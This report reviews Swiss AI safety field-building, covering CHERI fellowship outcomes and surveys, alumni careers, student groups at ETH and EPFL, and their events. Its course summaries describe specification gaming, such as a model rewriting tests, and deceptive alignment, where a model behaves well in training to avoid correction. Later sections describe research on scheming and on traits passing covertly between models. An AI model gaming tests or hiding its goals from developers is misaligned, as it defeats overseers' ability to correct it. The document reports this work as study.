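CHERI's fellows began the summer of 2022 less committed to a career in existential risk than those at Stanford and Cambridge. The small number of applicants may be one reason. Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder and director, agreed that this could have contributed, but said CHERI had also chosen some people because they knew little about existential risk or effective altruism.

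Nederlof regarded applicants who were new to the subject as high-risk, high-reward. Someone already committed had a better chance of getting into a similar programme if CHERI said no, so CHERI might make more difference by taking a newcomer. Most newcomers who applied had heard of the programme through Swiss university newsletters. They would have been at a disadvantage in Cambridge, where CERI judged candidates partly on their motivation to reduce existential risks.

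Lena, the ETH student who had already arranged her PhD, would be a poor choice by this reasoning. Imagine that CHERI could admit either ten students like her or ten newcomers. Of the committed students, nine enter the field after the programme, but 8.5 on average would have entered it anyway. Of the newcomers, only two enter the field, compared with 0.5 on average without the programme. In the notation used earlier:

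committed students: 10 × (0.9 − 0.85) = 0.5 additional careers

newcomers: 10 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 1.5 additional careers

In this example, the newcomers add three times as many careers as the committed students, although an organiser who counted placements would report nine for the committed group and only two for the newcomers. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many newcomers the programme persuades to enter the field. If only one in ten did, the newcomers would add 0.5 careers, the same as the committed students.

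The argument also leaves out the effect on applicants to other programmes. If CHERI rejects a committed student who then gets a place in Cambridge, somebody else loses that place. CHERI has in effect chosen its newcomer over that person, who may be just as able and need help just as much. The case for newcomers is therefore strongest if they would never have applied to another programme, which is plausible for someone who first read about existential risk in a university newsletter.

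There is some evidence from elsewhere that a summer programme can change newcomers' minds. The University of Chicago had an existential risk fellowship in 2022, open only to its students, and about two-thirds of the fellows were new to the subject or to effective altruism. An organiser reported that the newcomers came to think work on existential risk was far more important than they had before, and that many intended to work on it. But they had just spent a summer on the subject, funded by people who care about it, and their enthusiasm may fade within a year.

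CHERI may also have had less choice than Nederlof's explanation implies. It had about 80 applicants and might not have found 21 strong people among them who were already committed. In that case it would have had to admit some newcomers whatever its policy. Nederlof didn't say how many of the 21 had been chosen this way.

When Pivotal Research advertised the 2024 fellowship, it was still particularly keen on people with little experience, but it now wanted them to already have a deep interest in global catastrophic risks.

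## What CHERI's fellows produced and where they went

In the summer of 2022, the organisers of the Swiss, Stanford and Cambridge programmes gave all their fellows the same survey at the start, middle and end, called the Joint Existential Risk Initiative Survey (JERIS). The idea came from a conversation between CHERI's director, Naomi Nederlof, and someone who had helped design the Cambridge application process and later analysed the survey responses. JERIS covers only one of CHERI's three cohorts and relies on fellows' own ratings, but there seems to be nothing as detailed about the other two.

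### Who answered the survey

The three programmes had 78 fellows between them. Of these, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last one. Only 20 answered all three, although each programme set aside time for the questionnaires.

The organisers worried that fellows would hold back criticism if they thought someone might recognise them. Each fellow therefore made up a code from personal details and entered it on every questionnaire, so that the organisers could match answers without knowing names. But many fellows skipped a questionnaire, and the organisers lost another four sets of answers because some fellows had made up identical codes. They could match only 25 of the 50 final answers to one from the start of the summer.

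Fellows also weren't asked which programme they belonged to until the last questionnaire. If the 25 matched fellows split across the programmes in proportion to size, about seven came from CHERI, and everything in JERIS about how CHERI's fellows changed over the summer comes from them. The 28 fellows who never completed the last questionnaire may have got less out of the summer than the others.

| Question | All three programmes | CHERI's fellows |
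|---|---|---|
| Chance of a career in existential risk, at the start | About 0.8 | About one standard deviation lower |
| Change in that chance by the end | No rise on average | Larger changes, with four big drops and the biggest rise |
| Comfort with doing research | About the same at the start and end | No clear difference |
| Usefulness and friendliness of mentors | Mostly high | Slightly lower on average |
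| Enjoyment, out of 10 | Between 8 and 9 | About a point below Cambridge |
| Time lost to organisational problems | A few extreme answers | Three fellows lost 30 to 100 hours |
| Share of women | 14% to 30%, depending on the programme | Between Stanford (lowest) and Cambridge (highest) |

### Did fellows become more committed?

The organisers asked each fellow to estimate their probability of spending at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average estimate began at about 0.8 and did not rise.

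A ceiling effect may well explain this for the Stanford and Cambridge fellows, since people who already put their chances at 80% don't have much room to go up. It explains less about CHERI's fellows, who started lower. One of them reported the biggest rise in the survey, but four others became much less sure that they would have such a career. Those four may have been more than half of the CHERI fellows who answered at both the start and end of the summer.

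Larger changes would be expected if CHERI deliberately picked some people who knew little about the subject, as Naomi Nederlof said it did. A drop isn't necessarily a bad result, because it's better for someone to find out in eight weeks that they dislike this kind of research than three years into a PhD.

A more basic problem with using the average to judge the programmes is that fellows gave their first answer after they had won a place. A fellow might think they had a 60% chance of such a career without the fellowship and an 80% chance with it. They would answer 0.8 on the first day, because they already had a place, and 0.8 again on the last day if the summer went about as well as they expected. The survey would show no change, even though the fellowship had added 20 percentage points to their chances. To find the effect, the organisers would have had to ask fellows to estimate their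 chances if they had been turned down, or ask rejected applicants to estimate theirs.

They did ask what fellows would have done that summer without the programme. The most common answers across the three programmes were an internship unrelated to existential risk or effective altruism, independent research or study, activities unrelated to their career, and a job in effective altruism outside existential risk. Several of those who would have worked independently mentioned grants from FTX's regrantors, people whom the exchange's charitable fund had trusted to give away its money. That option disappeared when FTX collapsed in November. The programmes therefore probably led to some research that nobody would otherwise have done. Their effect on careers is much harder to infer, because a student who spends one summer at a bank can still apply for a job in AI safety the next year.

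Fellows ranked AI as the greatest existential risk by a wide margin both times they were asked, while climate change ranked lower by the end of the summer. Many were considering a PhD or another research role next, and others were considering technical AI alignment or community building. The organisers did not ask about career plans again at the end, so it is unclear whether the summer changed them.

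### Skills and contacts

Fellows also rated how much the programme had improved their research skills, on a scale where 5 meant as much as an academic internship of the same length. The average rating was 5.7. But on average they felt no more comfortable at the end than at the start about taking on a research project lasting a year or more. Many became slightly more comfortable, but a few became much less comfortable.

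Fellows said they had learned how to do research, but they became little more comfortable doing it. They may have improved while also discovering how hard research is, or they may have improved very little but wanted to believe the summer had been worth it. Many also started out confident, which left their ratings little room to rise (a ceiling effect). In all three programmes, fellows' comfort with entrepreneurial projects, such as starting an organisation, rose more than their comfort with research, although these were research programmes. The small gains in confidence may therefore be no more than young people would make over any busy summer.

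The person who analysed the answers suggested asking mentors whether their fellows had improved, and a reader agreed that this would be the easiest next step. Mentors' answers would also have been much more informative. Fellows who had never done an academic internship had to guess what one would have taught them, so the 5.7 is weak evidence that the programmes trained people about as well as an internship would have.

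CHERI's slightly lower mentor ratings may not mean much, because so few fellows answered and some may have read the lowest usefulness rating, "not very useful", as a harsher criticism than others did. The 30 to 100 hours that three fellows reported losing to organisational problems are more worrying, since they amount to about a tenth to a third of the eight-week full-time programme. But these fellows seemed to enjoy the summer anyway, and they may have counted time that could have been saved only under perfect conditions. By comparison, one Cambridge fellow reported losing 200 hours.

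The most favourable result for CHERI's partly in-person format was the number of contacts fellows made. At the end, fellows who had been partly or fully in person felt comfortable asking about ten others for a career-related favour, such as an introduction or advice on an application, compared with about four for fellows who had been entirely remote. The in-person groups expected to stay in touch with around five people, and the remote group with two.

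Ten people would be half the rest of a CHERI fellow's cohort, which had only eight scheduled days together. Fellows in all three programmes named networking among the most valuable parts, along with learning to do research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs, so those few days provided something they wanted. Nearly all of CHERI's fellows took part partly in person and nearly all of Cambridge's fully in person, so comparing the two formats largely means comparing the two programmes. CHERI's fellows may have got on well for some other reason, and nobody checked a year later how many favours they had actually asked for.

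Letting more fellows work in teams would have been a simpler way to build contacts. Many who worked alone thought a team would have made them more productive, and none of the few who worked in a team would rather have worked alone.

### The research

The closest thing to a public record of the research is the EA Forum's page on Pivotal Research, which lists posts tagged with the organisation's name. Excluding announcements and JERIS itself, it has 11 posts. Two date from the first London summer, and the other nine, posted by seven people, seem to come from CHERI's years in Switzerland. CHERI had about 51 fellows over its three summers, based on rough estimates of 14 in 2021 and 16 in 2023, so the list includes about one in seven.

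The true output must be larger. Fellows may have turned their projects into theses, published them in journals, given them to a mentor's organisation or not tagged them. Some took a long time to publish. One essay from the summer of 2022 appeared in November 2023, more than 14 months after the programme ended.

Only two of the nine posts are mainly about AI, one on the ethics of aligning artificial general intelligence with human values and the other on the structure of the AI industry. The rest are about pandemics, space, decision-making in institutions and general questions about catastrophic risk. This is surprising, since fellows in the 2022 survey overwhelmingly ranked AI as the greatest risk. Technical researchers may have preferred to publish at machine learning conferences or on their own forums, but there is little evidence of AI safety research that can be credited to CHERI.

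The earliest of the posts is by economics students who studied pandemics during part of their internships at CHERI and its Stanford counterpart. In *How can economists best contribute to pandemic prevention and preparedness?*, Rémi T and colleagues (2021) searched a database of academic papers and found that economists had paid little attention to epidemics before 2020. Covid changed this, but only about a third of the recent articles seemed at all relevant to preparing for the next pandemic. The students first guessed that 10 to 50 economists would still be working on the subject five years later, then raised the number to about 100.

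They argued that economists could help with pandemics much as they had with climate change, and that it was easier to enter the field while interest was high. Most of the post is a list of research questions. One is whether anyone can quantify the benefits of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Another is whether trade data could predict which places an outbreak will reach early. Lombardy, for example, has a major manufacturer of test swabs, so an outbreak of a respiratory disease anywhere might increase trade between the region and the places affected.

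The students said they were early in their careers and knew little about how pandemics work. Their post is more useful as a guide for other economics students than as a contribution to economics, and at least one reader was considering starting a project on one of its topics. It is a good example of the work the Long-Term Future Fund's evaluator had expected from the first programme, which is valuable mainly for what it might lead to.

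*Security Among The Stars* (Lankhof, 2023), the late essay from 2022, goes through the main existential risks one by one to assess whether settling other planets would make humanity safer. A supervolcano would no longer threaten everyone, but a rogue AI would be as dangerous as before. A settlement that depended on supplies from Earth could also die out after a disaster that never touched it directly. Lankhof therefore recommends making settlements resilient enough to stop a local catastrophe from spreading, but notes that the added cost makes them less likely to pay for themselves. The essay concludes that people will go to space anyway, for profit, adventure and national pride, so those who worry about extinction should try to influence how they do it.

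A reader objected that very good shelters on Earth would probably offer most of the same protection far more cheaply. Lankhof agreed that such shelters were a good idea but said they didn't attract the same excitement or investment. Another reader argued that people in a shelter would find it too easy to break their isolation, whereas settlers on Mars would have no choice. These points are reasonable, but the essay's claim that settlement can improve humanity's security at "a manageable cost" is hard to judge without comparing settlement with shelters.

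Another fellow from the same summer, mentored by Joseph Levin, also worked on space and listed ways that bad space governance could do harm. Some are fairly near-term, such as crowded orbits, or the risk that technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Others lie in the very distant future, including a regime that uses its control of space to rule everybody on Earth. The fellow spent much of the summer on a research agenda for a separate project, the Space Futures Initiative. The fellow had planned a longer series of posts but abandoned it and published the existing drafts unrevised in July 2023.

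*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) is by far the most substantial piece. It maps the companies that make frontier AI possible, from the manufacturers of the machines that print chips to the labs that train the models. Aguirre, then at the University of São Paulo and a company called Palver, thanks CHERI for funding and support but doesn't mention a fellowship. Aguirre also thanks the Cambridge-Boston Alignment Initiative, so CHERI can claim only part of the credit.

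Aguirre profiled 25 companies and checked every pair of them for links. The paper's 300 relationships are these pairs, not separate deals. Aguirre also listed about 80 mergers and acquisitions worth more than $100 million and at least 40 antitrust cases.

The map shows that companies had come to dominate their own part of the chain mostly by growing, not by buying competitors. Chip manufacturers and the firms that supply their machines were increasingly taking over earlier steps in production, while AI labs and cloud providers mostly formed partnerships. In the best-known partnership, Microsoft provided OpenAI with computing power to train its models and got AI for its products. Aguirre suggests several reasons for these close ties, including the labs' need for guaranteed access to computing power, the high cost of negotiating joint research, and secrecy.

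This matters for AI governance because competition law and safety policy can conflict. Regulators who want to slow the race between labs might prefer a few large companies that can agree on common standards, but antitrust authorities might see such an agreement as collusion. A few large companies would also hold a great deal of power. Aguirre's forum summary, *Mapping How Alliances, Acquisitions, and Antitrust are Shaping the Frontier AI Industry*, presents the explanations as tentative and calls for much more empirical research. The paper doesn't test the explanations, but other researchers can use its map as a starting point.

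### Careers that can be traced

The clearest case is Tao Burga. In November 2022, a forum user called Tao posted a long list of ways to improve institutional decision-making. The post received more votes than any other research post on the forum's list. *Tao Burga*, a profile by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, mentions research on the same subject at Pivotal, CHERI's later name. The forum user and Burga are almost certainly the same person, and the post's date suggests that Burga was in the 2022 cohort.

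Burga was studying behavioural decision sciences at Brown University in the United States and wrote a thesis on the risks of using AI in nuclear command. After graduating, Burga became a fellow at IAPS, working on compute governance, the oversight of the computing power used for AI. Burga then forecast AI's effects on society at New York University and became a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank. The work there includes AI policy and export controls, according to IFP's *Tao Burga*. Burga also wrote a working paper with Tim Fist and Vivek Chilukuri on securing the AI chip supply chain, according to CNAS's *Tao Burga*.

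This is the sort of career that CHERI hoped to launch, but how much it contributed is uncertain. At Brown, Burga also co-led an AI safety group and helped run a training programme on AI policy, either of which could have led to the same jobs. Burga's research at CHERI was about institutions in general, not AI chips. The career also did not add anyone to the community in Switzerland.

Burga's profiles at IFP and CNAS go back as far as a research assistant job at Brown but do not mention CHERI or Pivotal, so a reader of either would not connect Burga with Switzerland. Other former fellows, including successful ones, may be just as hard to find.

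Less is known about the others. The fellow who wrote about space governance had decided by July 2023 not to continue that work. Aguirre was still affiliated with a Brazilian university when the paper on the AI industry came out.

### Pivotal's 129 alumni

Pivotal's own *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) lists where some of the fellowship's 129 alumni have gone, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, IAPS and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Others have started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and Max Planck, and a handful have founded organisations, including PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact.

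Only the first three of the seven cohorts were held in Switzerland, and the other four were in London. By the estimate above, the Swiss cohorts account for about 51 of the 129 alumni, or 40%. Pivotal does not say which cohort the alumni at each employer or PhD programme attended. Burga could be the person at IAPS, but all the others could have attended in London. EPFL is the only Swiss institution named, and even the student there may not have attended a programme in Switzerland.

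CHERI's fellows have had at least two and a half years to find work in the field, and those from 2021 have had nearly five. Pivotal's seventh cohort finished on 10 April 2026, according to Harvard Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow*, ten days before Pivotal published its figures. But the London fellows had competed with far more applicants for their places, so more of them would probably have found a job in AI safety without any help. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the successes evenly across the cohorts.

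In April 2024, Pivotal Research described its past fellowships as "a significant stepping stone" to careers inside and outside the field. This is the one statement that must be about the Swiss fellows, because the first London programme had not yet begun. Pivotal gave no names or numbers, and it was advertising for applicants at the time.

### The study of 647 fellows

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 67 from Pivotal. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety.

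Clay produced that number quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Several readers were surprised it was so high. The sample probably inflates it too, because Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who now works in AI policy has much more reason to do so than someone who went into banking.

For example, suppose Pivotal had about 104 alumni before its 2026 cohorts, and 67 of them appear in the data. If 80% of those 67 but only 40% of the other 37 work in AI safety, the true share is about 66%. The 40% is invented, and the study has no separate figure for Pivotal or for the Swiss cohorts. CHERI's fellows might be especially easy to miss, since someone from 2022 may list the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative without mentioning its new name.

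The figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable. Of the 67 Pivotal fellows, eight had done another fellowship before and ten did one afterwards. Those ten are 15% of the fellows, compared with 11% across all nine programmes, a difference of two or three people. Clay thinks it inefficient for so many fellows to do a second programme. But one reader pointed out that a fellowship funds and mentors people through a career change, and some need six months while others need three. For CHERI, which took newcomers, a place on a more demanding programme the next year would have been a good outcome.

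A fellow who stays in AI may also end up working on what the programme was meant to guard against. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the 647, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. One reader thought this breakdown was essential to judging whether a fellowship does good on balance. Clay's data can't show how many of the 647 would have entered the field without a fellowship, or how much a particular fellowship adds to someone's career. Several people who run such programmes have said they really want the second figure.

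## Courses and reading groups at ETH Zurich and EPFL

Volunteers in the student groups at ETH Zurich and EPFL run introductory courses, discuss new papers and hold public evenings on the future of AI. The groups are open to almost anyone who signs up and usually take an evening a week. This is a much smaller commitment than CHERI, which took in about 51 people over three summers and paid them to do research.

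### Zurich AI Safety

ZAIS started as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA). It has organised talks, courses and social events since 2022, according to Marcel Steimke, who posted its 2025 call for a director. The EA Forum's entry for the Zürich AI Alignment Group, almost certainly the same group under its old name, describes an introductory course every semester, a seminar on recent papers and joint research projects. The group seems to have changed its name in 2025. That summer, its open meetup, *AI Futures Unplugged*, still used the old name, while Steimke's call used the new one.

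According to *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, the organisers had a recognised student organisation at ETH, which let them arrange rooms at the university, mostly for free, before they had any money for their first conference. The grant came through only a month before the event on 27 September 2025, so ETH must have recognised the organisation by about August. The organisation was presumably ZAIS, which co-hosted the conference, but the date of recognition doesn't seem to be public.

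Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) had no paid staff in 2025. It was applying with EA Switzerland for money to hire one or two directors, and encouraged candidates to come forward before it had a job to offer. By early 2026 it had seven volunteers and enough funding for one full-time director for 14 months, starting in May. The salary offered was CHF 75,000 a year. Applicants needed a Swiss work permit or citizenship of Switzerland, the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The last step was an hour-long call with the group's main funder. It is not clear who got the job.

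The new director's main task was career advice, which EA Switzerland had provided until then. ZAIS wanted to advise students and also experienced engineers at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, who are hard for a student group to reach. The director would also look for ETH professors and PhD students whose work is relevant to AI safety, and make sure volunteers followed through on their events. ZAIS planned to refer people to MATS, BlueDot Impact, ERA in Cambridge and SPAR, a part-time research programme. All four are based abroad or online, so some people who follow the advice may well leave Zurich.

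### Safe AI Lausanne

Safe AI Lausanne (SAIL) is a commission of EA Lausanne, an association at EPFL and the neighbouring University of Lausanne (UNIL). In Swiss associations, a commission is usually a working group that chooses its own activities but relies on the parent association's statutes and accounts. SAIL seems to work this way, since it refers readers to EA Lausanne's statutes and mentions none of its own. In EPFL's events calendar, SAIL also called itself a student association, probably because EA Lausanne is one.

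The arrangement saves the organisers a lot of administration, because they don't need to found an association or open a bank account before they can book a lecture hall. But it also makes SAIL more closely tied to effective altruism than ZAIS is. ZAIS works with EA Switzerland but has its own name and now its own budget for staff. A student who dislikes the movement might be more willing to join the Zurich group.

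SAIL describes itself as a young group with many projects that nobody has started yet, and invites newcomers to propose their own. Day to day, it seems to communicate with members mostly through a Telegram chat.

### Four Thursdays at EPFL

The *AI Safety Fellowship* took place on four Thursday evenings in March and April 2026, with a week off for Easter. In each 90-minute session, participants read for 40 minutes and then discussed the text. Dinner was free, and there was no homework. The main text was the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook by the French centre CeSIA. The course was for bachelor's and master's students who knew the basics of machine learning, and the organisers asked people to sign up only if they could attend at least three sessions.

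Participants in discussion groups often haven't done the reading. Reading during the sessions solves this, but it also limited reading time to two hours and 40 minutes over the whole course.

The first week covered why aligning an AI system differs from debugging a program. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line and correct it. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on billions of numbers adjusted during training, so there may be no single place to correct a tendency to flatter users, for example. A misaligned model may not even have a fault in the usual sense, because it may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

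The second week covered this problem as specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. If developers reward a coding model for passing tests, the model may learn to rewrite the tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to avoid writing the objective down. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. However, people can reward only what looks good to them. They may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and they can't reliably judge work beyond their abilities.

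The third week covered why even a perfect objective might not be enough. Inner alignment is about whether a model ends up with the goal its developers trained it towards. Suppose a robot learns to find its way out of mazes in which the exit is always green. It may have learned to look for exits or for green things, and its developers will notice the difference only in a maze with a green wall. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained towards. In deceptive alignment, such a model behaves well during training so that its developers don't change it, and pursues its own goal later.

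The last week was again about the weakness of human feedback. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, for instance by having a second model point out errors. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation simulates the problem with existing models, by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers to see whether it copies the mistakes or does better than the weaker model. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system more capable than they are.

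The EPFL course had only six hours, over four Thursdays in Lausanne, to cover its topics. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a course by the student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also has no homework but meets for two hours a week over eight weeks, or 16 hours in total. It includes AI policy, forecasts of AI progress and evidence that existing models are misaligned, none of which the EPFL course listed as a topic. Students at EPFL would have learned why alignment might be hard, but probably not much about what governments could do about it. The Zurich course is between the two in length, at six weeks.

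Safe AI Lausanne (SAIL), EPFL's AI safety group, seems the most likely organiser of the course, but the listing doesn't name a host. SAIL opened a fortnightly reading group in the same building the evening before the course's first session. The two would have gone well together, since the course required no knowledge of AI safety and SAIL planned to discuss research papers in the reading group, though beginners were welcome there too.

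### From a discussion in Zurich to a published paper

The paper discussions in Zurich are more demanding. Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) recommends some machine learning experience and suggests that people look through the syllabus of an alignment course beforehand to see whether they know the topics. It listed a May 2026 session as one hour long.

People can still come without having read the paper. In April 2026 the group discussed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Zurich AI Safety suggested which sections to read and had someone summarise them before the discussion. At another session, Alex Lloyd presented a paper Lloyd had co-written with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals.

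The best-documented example is a session on subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although the researchers had removed any data that mentioned the trait. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. By April 2026 the paper had appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

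This could matter in practice because developers often train models on text that other models have written. If a teacher model has a hidden flaw, checking its text for suspicious content may not be enough.

Zurich AI Safety also put unfinished research by Isaia Gisler of ETH on that evening's programme. Gisler was studying whether the effect occurs in ordinary language. The listing has no date, but the session must have taken place after Cloud and colleagues published their paper in July 2025, and probably before Gisler's paper came out in March 2026.

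In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave a teacher model instructions about an animal. They then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, so that it could choose the wording but not the meaning. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained a second student on paraphrases from a teacher with no instructions about animals.

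The student of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, 3.6 for owls, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The owl effect was not statistically significant because it varied more from question to question. The significance tests measure variation between questions, not between training runs, so the small effects for elephants and wolves may just be differences between two runs.

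More surprisingly, the effect also appeared when the sentences insulted the animal. A dolphin-loving teacher rephrased statements such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies, and its student still named dolphins a little over half the time. That was 18.1 points more often than the comparison student, which had trained on equally unkind sentences. The comparison student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%, so merely reading about dolphins doesn't explain the difference.

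Gisler and colleagues conclude that filtering text for suspicious content is not enough to stop a trait from spreading, and suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. The evidence is still fairly narrow, since they used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student and tested only its preferences among animals. No human checked all the paraphrases, so a few slight differences in meaning may have remained. Rephrasing is also a mechanical task, and a student trained to argue against dolphins might have changed its preference.

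The paper was accepted for the main programme of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in Rabat in March 2026. Three months later, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the effect with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a preference for tigers. It also proposed a mechanism, which Gisler and colleagues had left open. The preference seems to depend on a single steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in one direction. These findings make it less likely that the Zurich result was peculiar to one model or one set of sentences.

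The Zurich group discussed one piece of research before it was finished. That research later appeared at a major conference, and other researchers built on it within months. It is unclear how much the group contributed, since Gisler's two supervisors were at Cambridge and Peking University and Gisler had sent an earlier version to a workshop in October 2025. The discussion may have improved the paper, or Gisler may only have told a dozen interested people about work that was already going well. Gisler stayed involved in the local community, and Santos and colleagues thank Gisler for supporting the conference planned for November 2026.

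### AI Futures evenings and a retreat

ZAIS has a separate series, *AI Futures*, for people who don't want to read technical papers. It began in 2025 as six evenings, each with a short explanation followed by exercises and group discussion. The topics were, in order, how today's AI works and how experts forecast its progress, alignment and governance, and what the world might look like after human-level AI and how to plan for it. The series covered a much wider range of topics than the EPFL course, in less technical depth. According to Steimke's call for a director, the sessions attracted up to 40 new participants each.

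The series continued in 2026 with some new topics, including the economy after human-level AI, and EA Switzerland hosted at least one evening. An evening on forecasting had at least 65 sign-ups and was almost full.

Between these evenings, ZAIS runs *AI Futures Unplugged*, an open meetup at PEAKS with no talk, agenda or preparation. The Zurich organisers also advertised a more demanding *ML Bootcamp study group* in 2025. Its members worked through a shortened version of ARENA, an engineering course that teaches people to build, train and examine language models. The official ARENA programme accepts very few applicants, so the study group let people learn the material if they had been rejected or hadn't applied.

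ZAIS scheduled its first community retreat for 24 to 26 July 2026, at a youth hostel in Richterswil on Lake Zurich. Organising it was one of the new director's first tasks. The CHERI survey gives some reason to expect that a weekend together would help, since CHERI fellows made many contacts in only a few days. But those fellows also shared a summer of research. There seems to be no public report on the retreat's results.

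### How many people come

The groups advertise most of their events on Luma, a website that shows how many people are "going" before an event and how many "went" afterwards. The table separates the two.

| Event | Organiser | Went | Signed up beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Intro Evening*, ETH | Zurich student group | 53 | |
| Paper discussion on scheming | Zurich AI Safety | 23 | |
| Paper discussion on Claude Mythos Preview | Zurich AI Safety | 16 | |
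| Paper discussion on subliminal learning | Zurich AI Safety | 12 | |
| Four-session course, EPFL | Probably SAIL | 16 | |
| Reading group, EPFL | Safe AI Lausanne | 7 | |
| AI Futures evening on forecasting, 2026 | Zurich AI Safety | | At least 65 |
| AI Futures evening on alignment, 2025 | Zurich AI Safety | | 4 |
| Open meetup, summer 2025 | ZAIA | | 17 |
| Open meetup at PEAKS | ZAIS | | 8 |
| Machine learning study group, 2025 | Zurich organisers | | 7 |
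| Another paper discussion | Zurich AI Safety | | 4 |

The sign-up counts are of little use for comparing events, because they depend on how long before the event somebody checked the page. An evening event with four sign-ups two weeks before might have had 40 by the day itself.

The attendance figures are better, but they may still be too high. Luma's "went" figure may be little more than the sign-up list, including some people who stayed at home. The EPFL course has one figure for all four sessions, which doesn't show how many people came back after the first Thursday.

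The three paper discussions in Zurich averaged 17 attendees. A co-author of the paper spoke at the largest, which may have raised attendance, although three sessions are too few to tell. This is quite a good size for a regular technical discussion, because a much larger group would make it harder for everyone to speak. Some people probably came to all three sessions, so adding up the attendance figures would overstate how many people the group reaches. Neither group has published a count of its regular members.

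### Research and careers

Gisler's paper is the clearest case of published research with a documented link to one of the groups. The Zürich AI Alignment Group's entry mentions joint research projects but doesn't list any. Lloyd's paper with Apollo Research was already finished when Lloyd presented it, so it can't be credited to the reading group. SAIL has no comparable paper.

Careers are harder still to trace because neither group has published how many people finished its courses or how many later found a job or a PhD place in AI safety. Several volunteers have gained experience in running courses and conferences, which is useful in a field short of organisers, but nobody has tracked what they did afterwards.

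Other student groups publish at least some figures. MIT AI Alignment, for example, reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. The paper count is more useful to a prospective funder than an attendance list, but MIT students write many papers anyway, and the group doesn't estimate how many of the 43 it contributed to.

In 2025, ZAIS wanted to follow up with course participants and help them find roles. Its 2026 advert for a director included tracking the progress of people who receive career advice among the job's duties. The director was also meant to build whatever ZAIS needed to "demonstrate impact" and to raise money for the period after the first 14 months. The group's funding may therefore depend on figures that it didn't collect while volunteers ran everything.

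80,000 Hours' example about BlueDot Impact allows a very rough guess at such figures. At the same rates, two of the 16 people on the EPFL course would end up in the field, but the course itself would add only about a fifth of a career, so the organisers would have to run it four or five times to add one person. That would still be cheap, since volunteers run each round in their evenings and dinners are almost the only expense.

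## Conferences, panels and hackathons

The Swiss groups have also organised events that last an evening, a day or a weekend. These can attract people who would not commit to a weekly course, and large ones can bring employers from abroad. But it is hard to find out what attendees did afterwards.

### A training day and a panel at EPFL

The *AI Safety Training Day* (2023) took place at EPFL on 21 October, from 10 am to 6 pm. It began with an introduction to the field, then covered threat models (accounts of how AI could cause serious harm), technical safety and governance. Participants discussed the material with each other and with the organisers. Even allowing for breaks, they probably spent about as many hours on AI safety as students on EPFL's four-week course in 2026, and they covered governance as well. However, they didn't have weeks to read more or find out whether their interest would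 last. There seems to be no public record of how many people attended or how many later joined a local group.

In March 2024, Safe AI Lausanne invited four speakers to a panel on the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme led by ETH Zurich and EPFL, and on how to combine safety with innovation. Carmela Troncoso, an EPFL professor, led the initiative's research on the security and privacy of language models. Sabine Süsstrunk, also an EPFL professor, was president of the Swiss Science Council. The other two were Václav Volhejn, a machine learning scientist at the AI security company Lakera, and Konrad Seifert, co-head of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The discussion lasted an hour and a quarter.

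The event page shows 72 people attending, compared with 53 at the introductory evening in Zurich. The speakers may have mattered more to the student group than the audience size, because the panel gave the group a reason to contact senior researchers who would probably never come to a reading group. It is unclear whether any of these researchers worked with the group afterwards.

### Weekend hackathons

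EA Lausanne's *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon* was the EPFL site of an international event held over the weekend of 31 October to 2 November 2025. It opened with a talk by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Small teams then had the weekend to build a statistical model of AI progress, design a way to monitor it, or write a policy brief based on forecasts. They had to submit a report at the end, and the organisers recommended publishing the code too. Mentors helped the teams, each team could get $400 of cloud computing, and participants didn't need forecasting experience.

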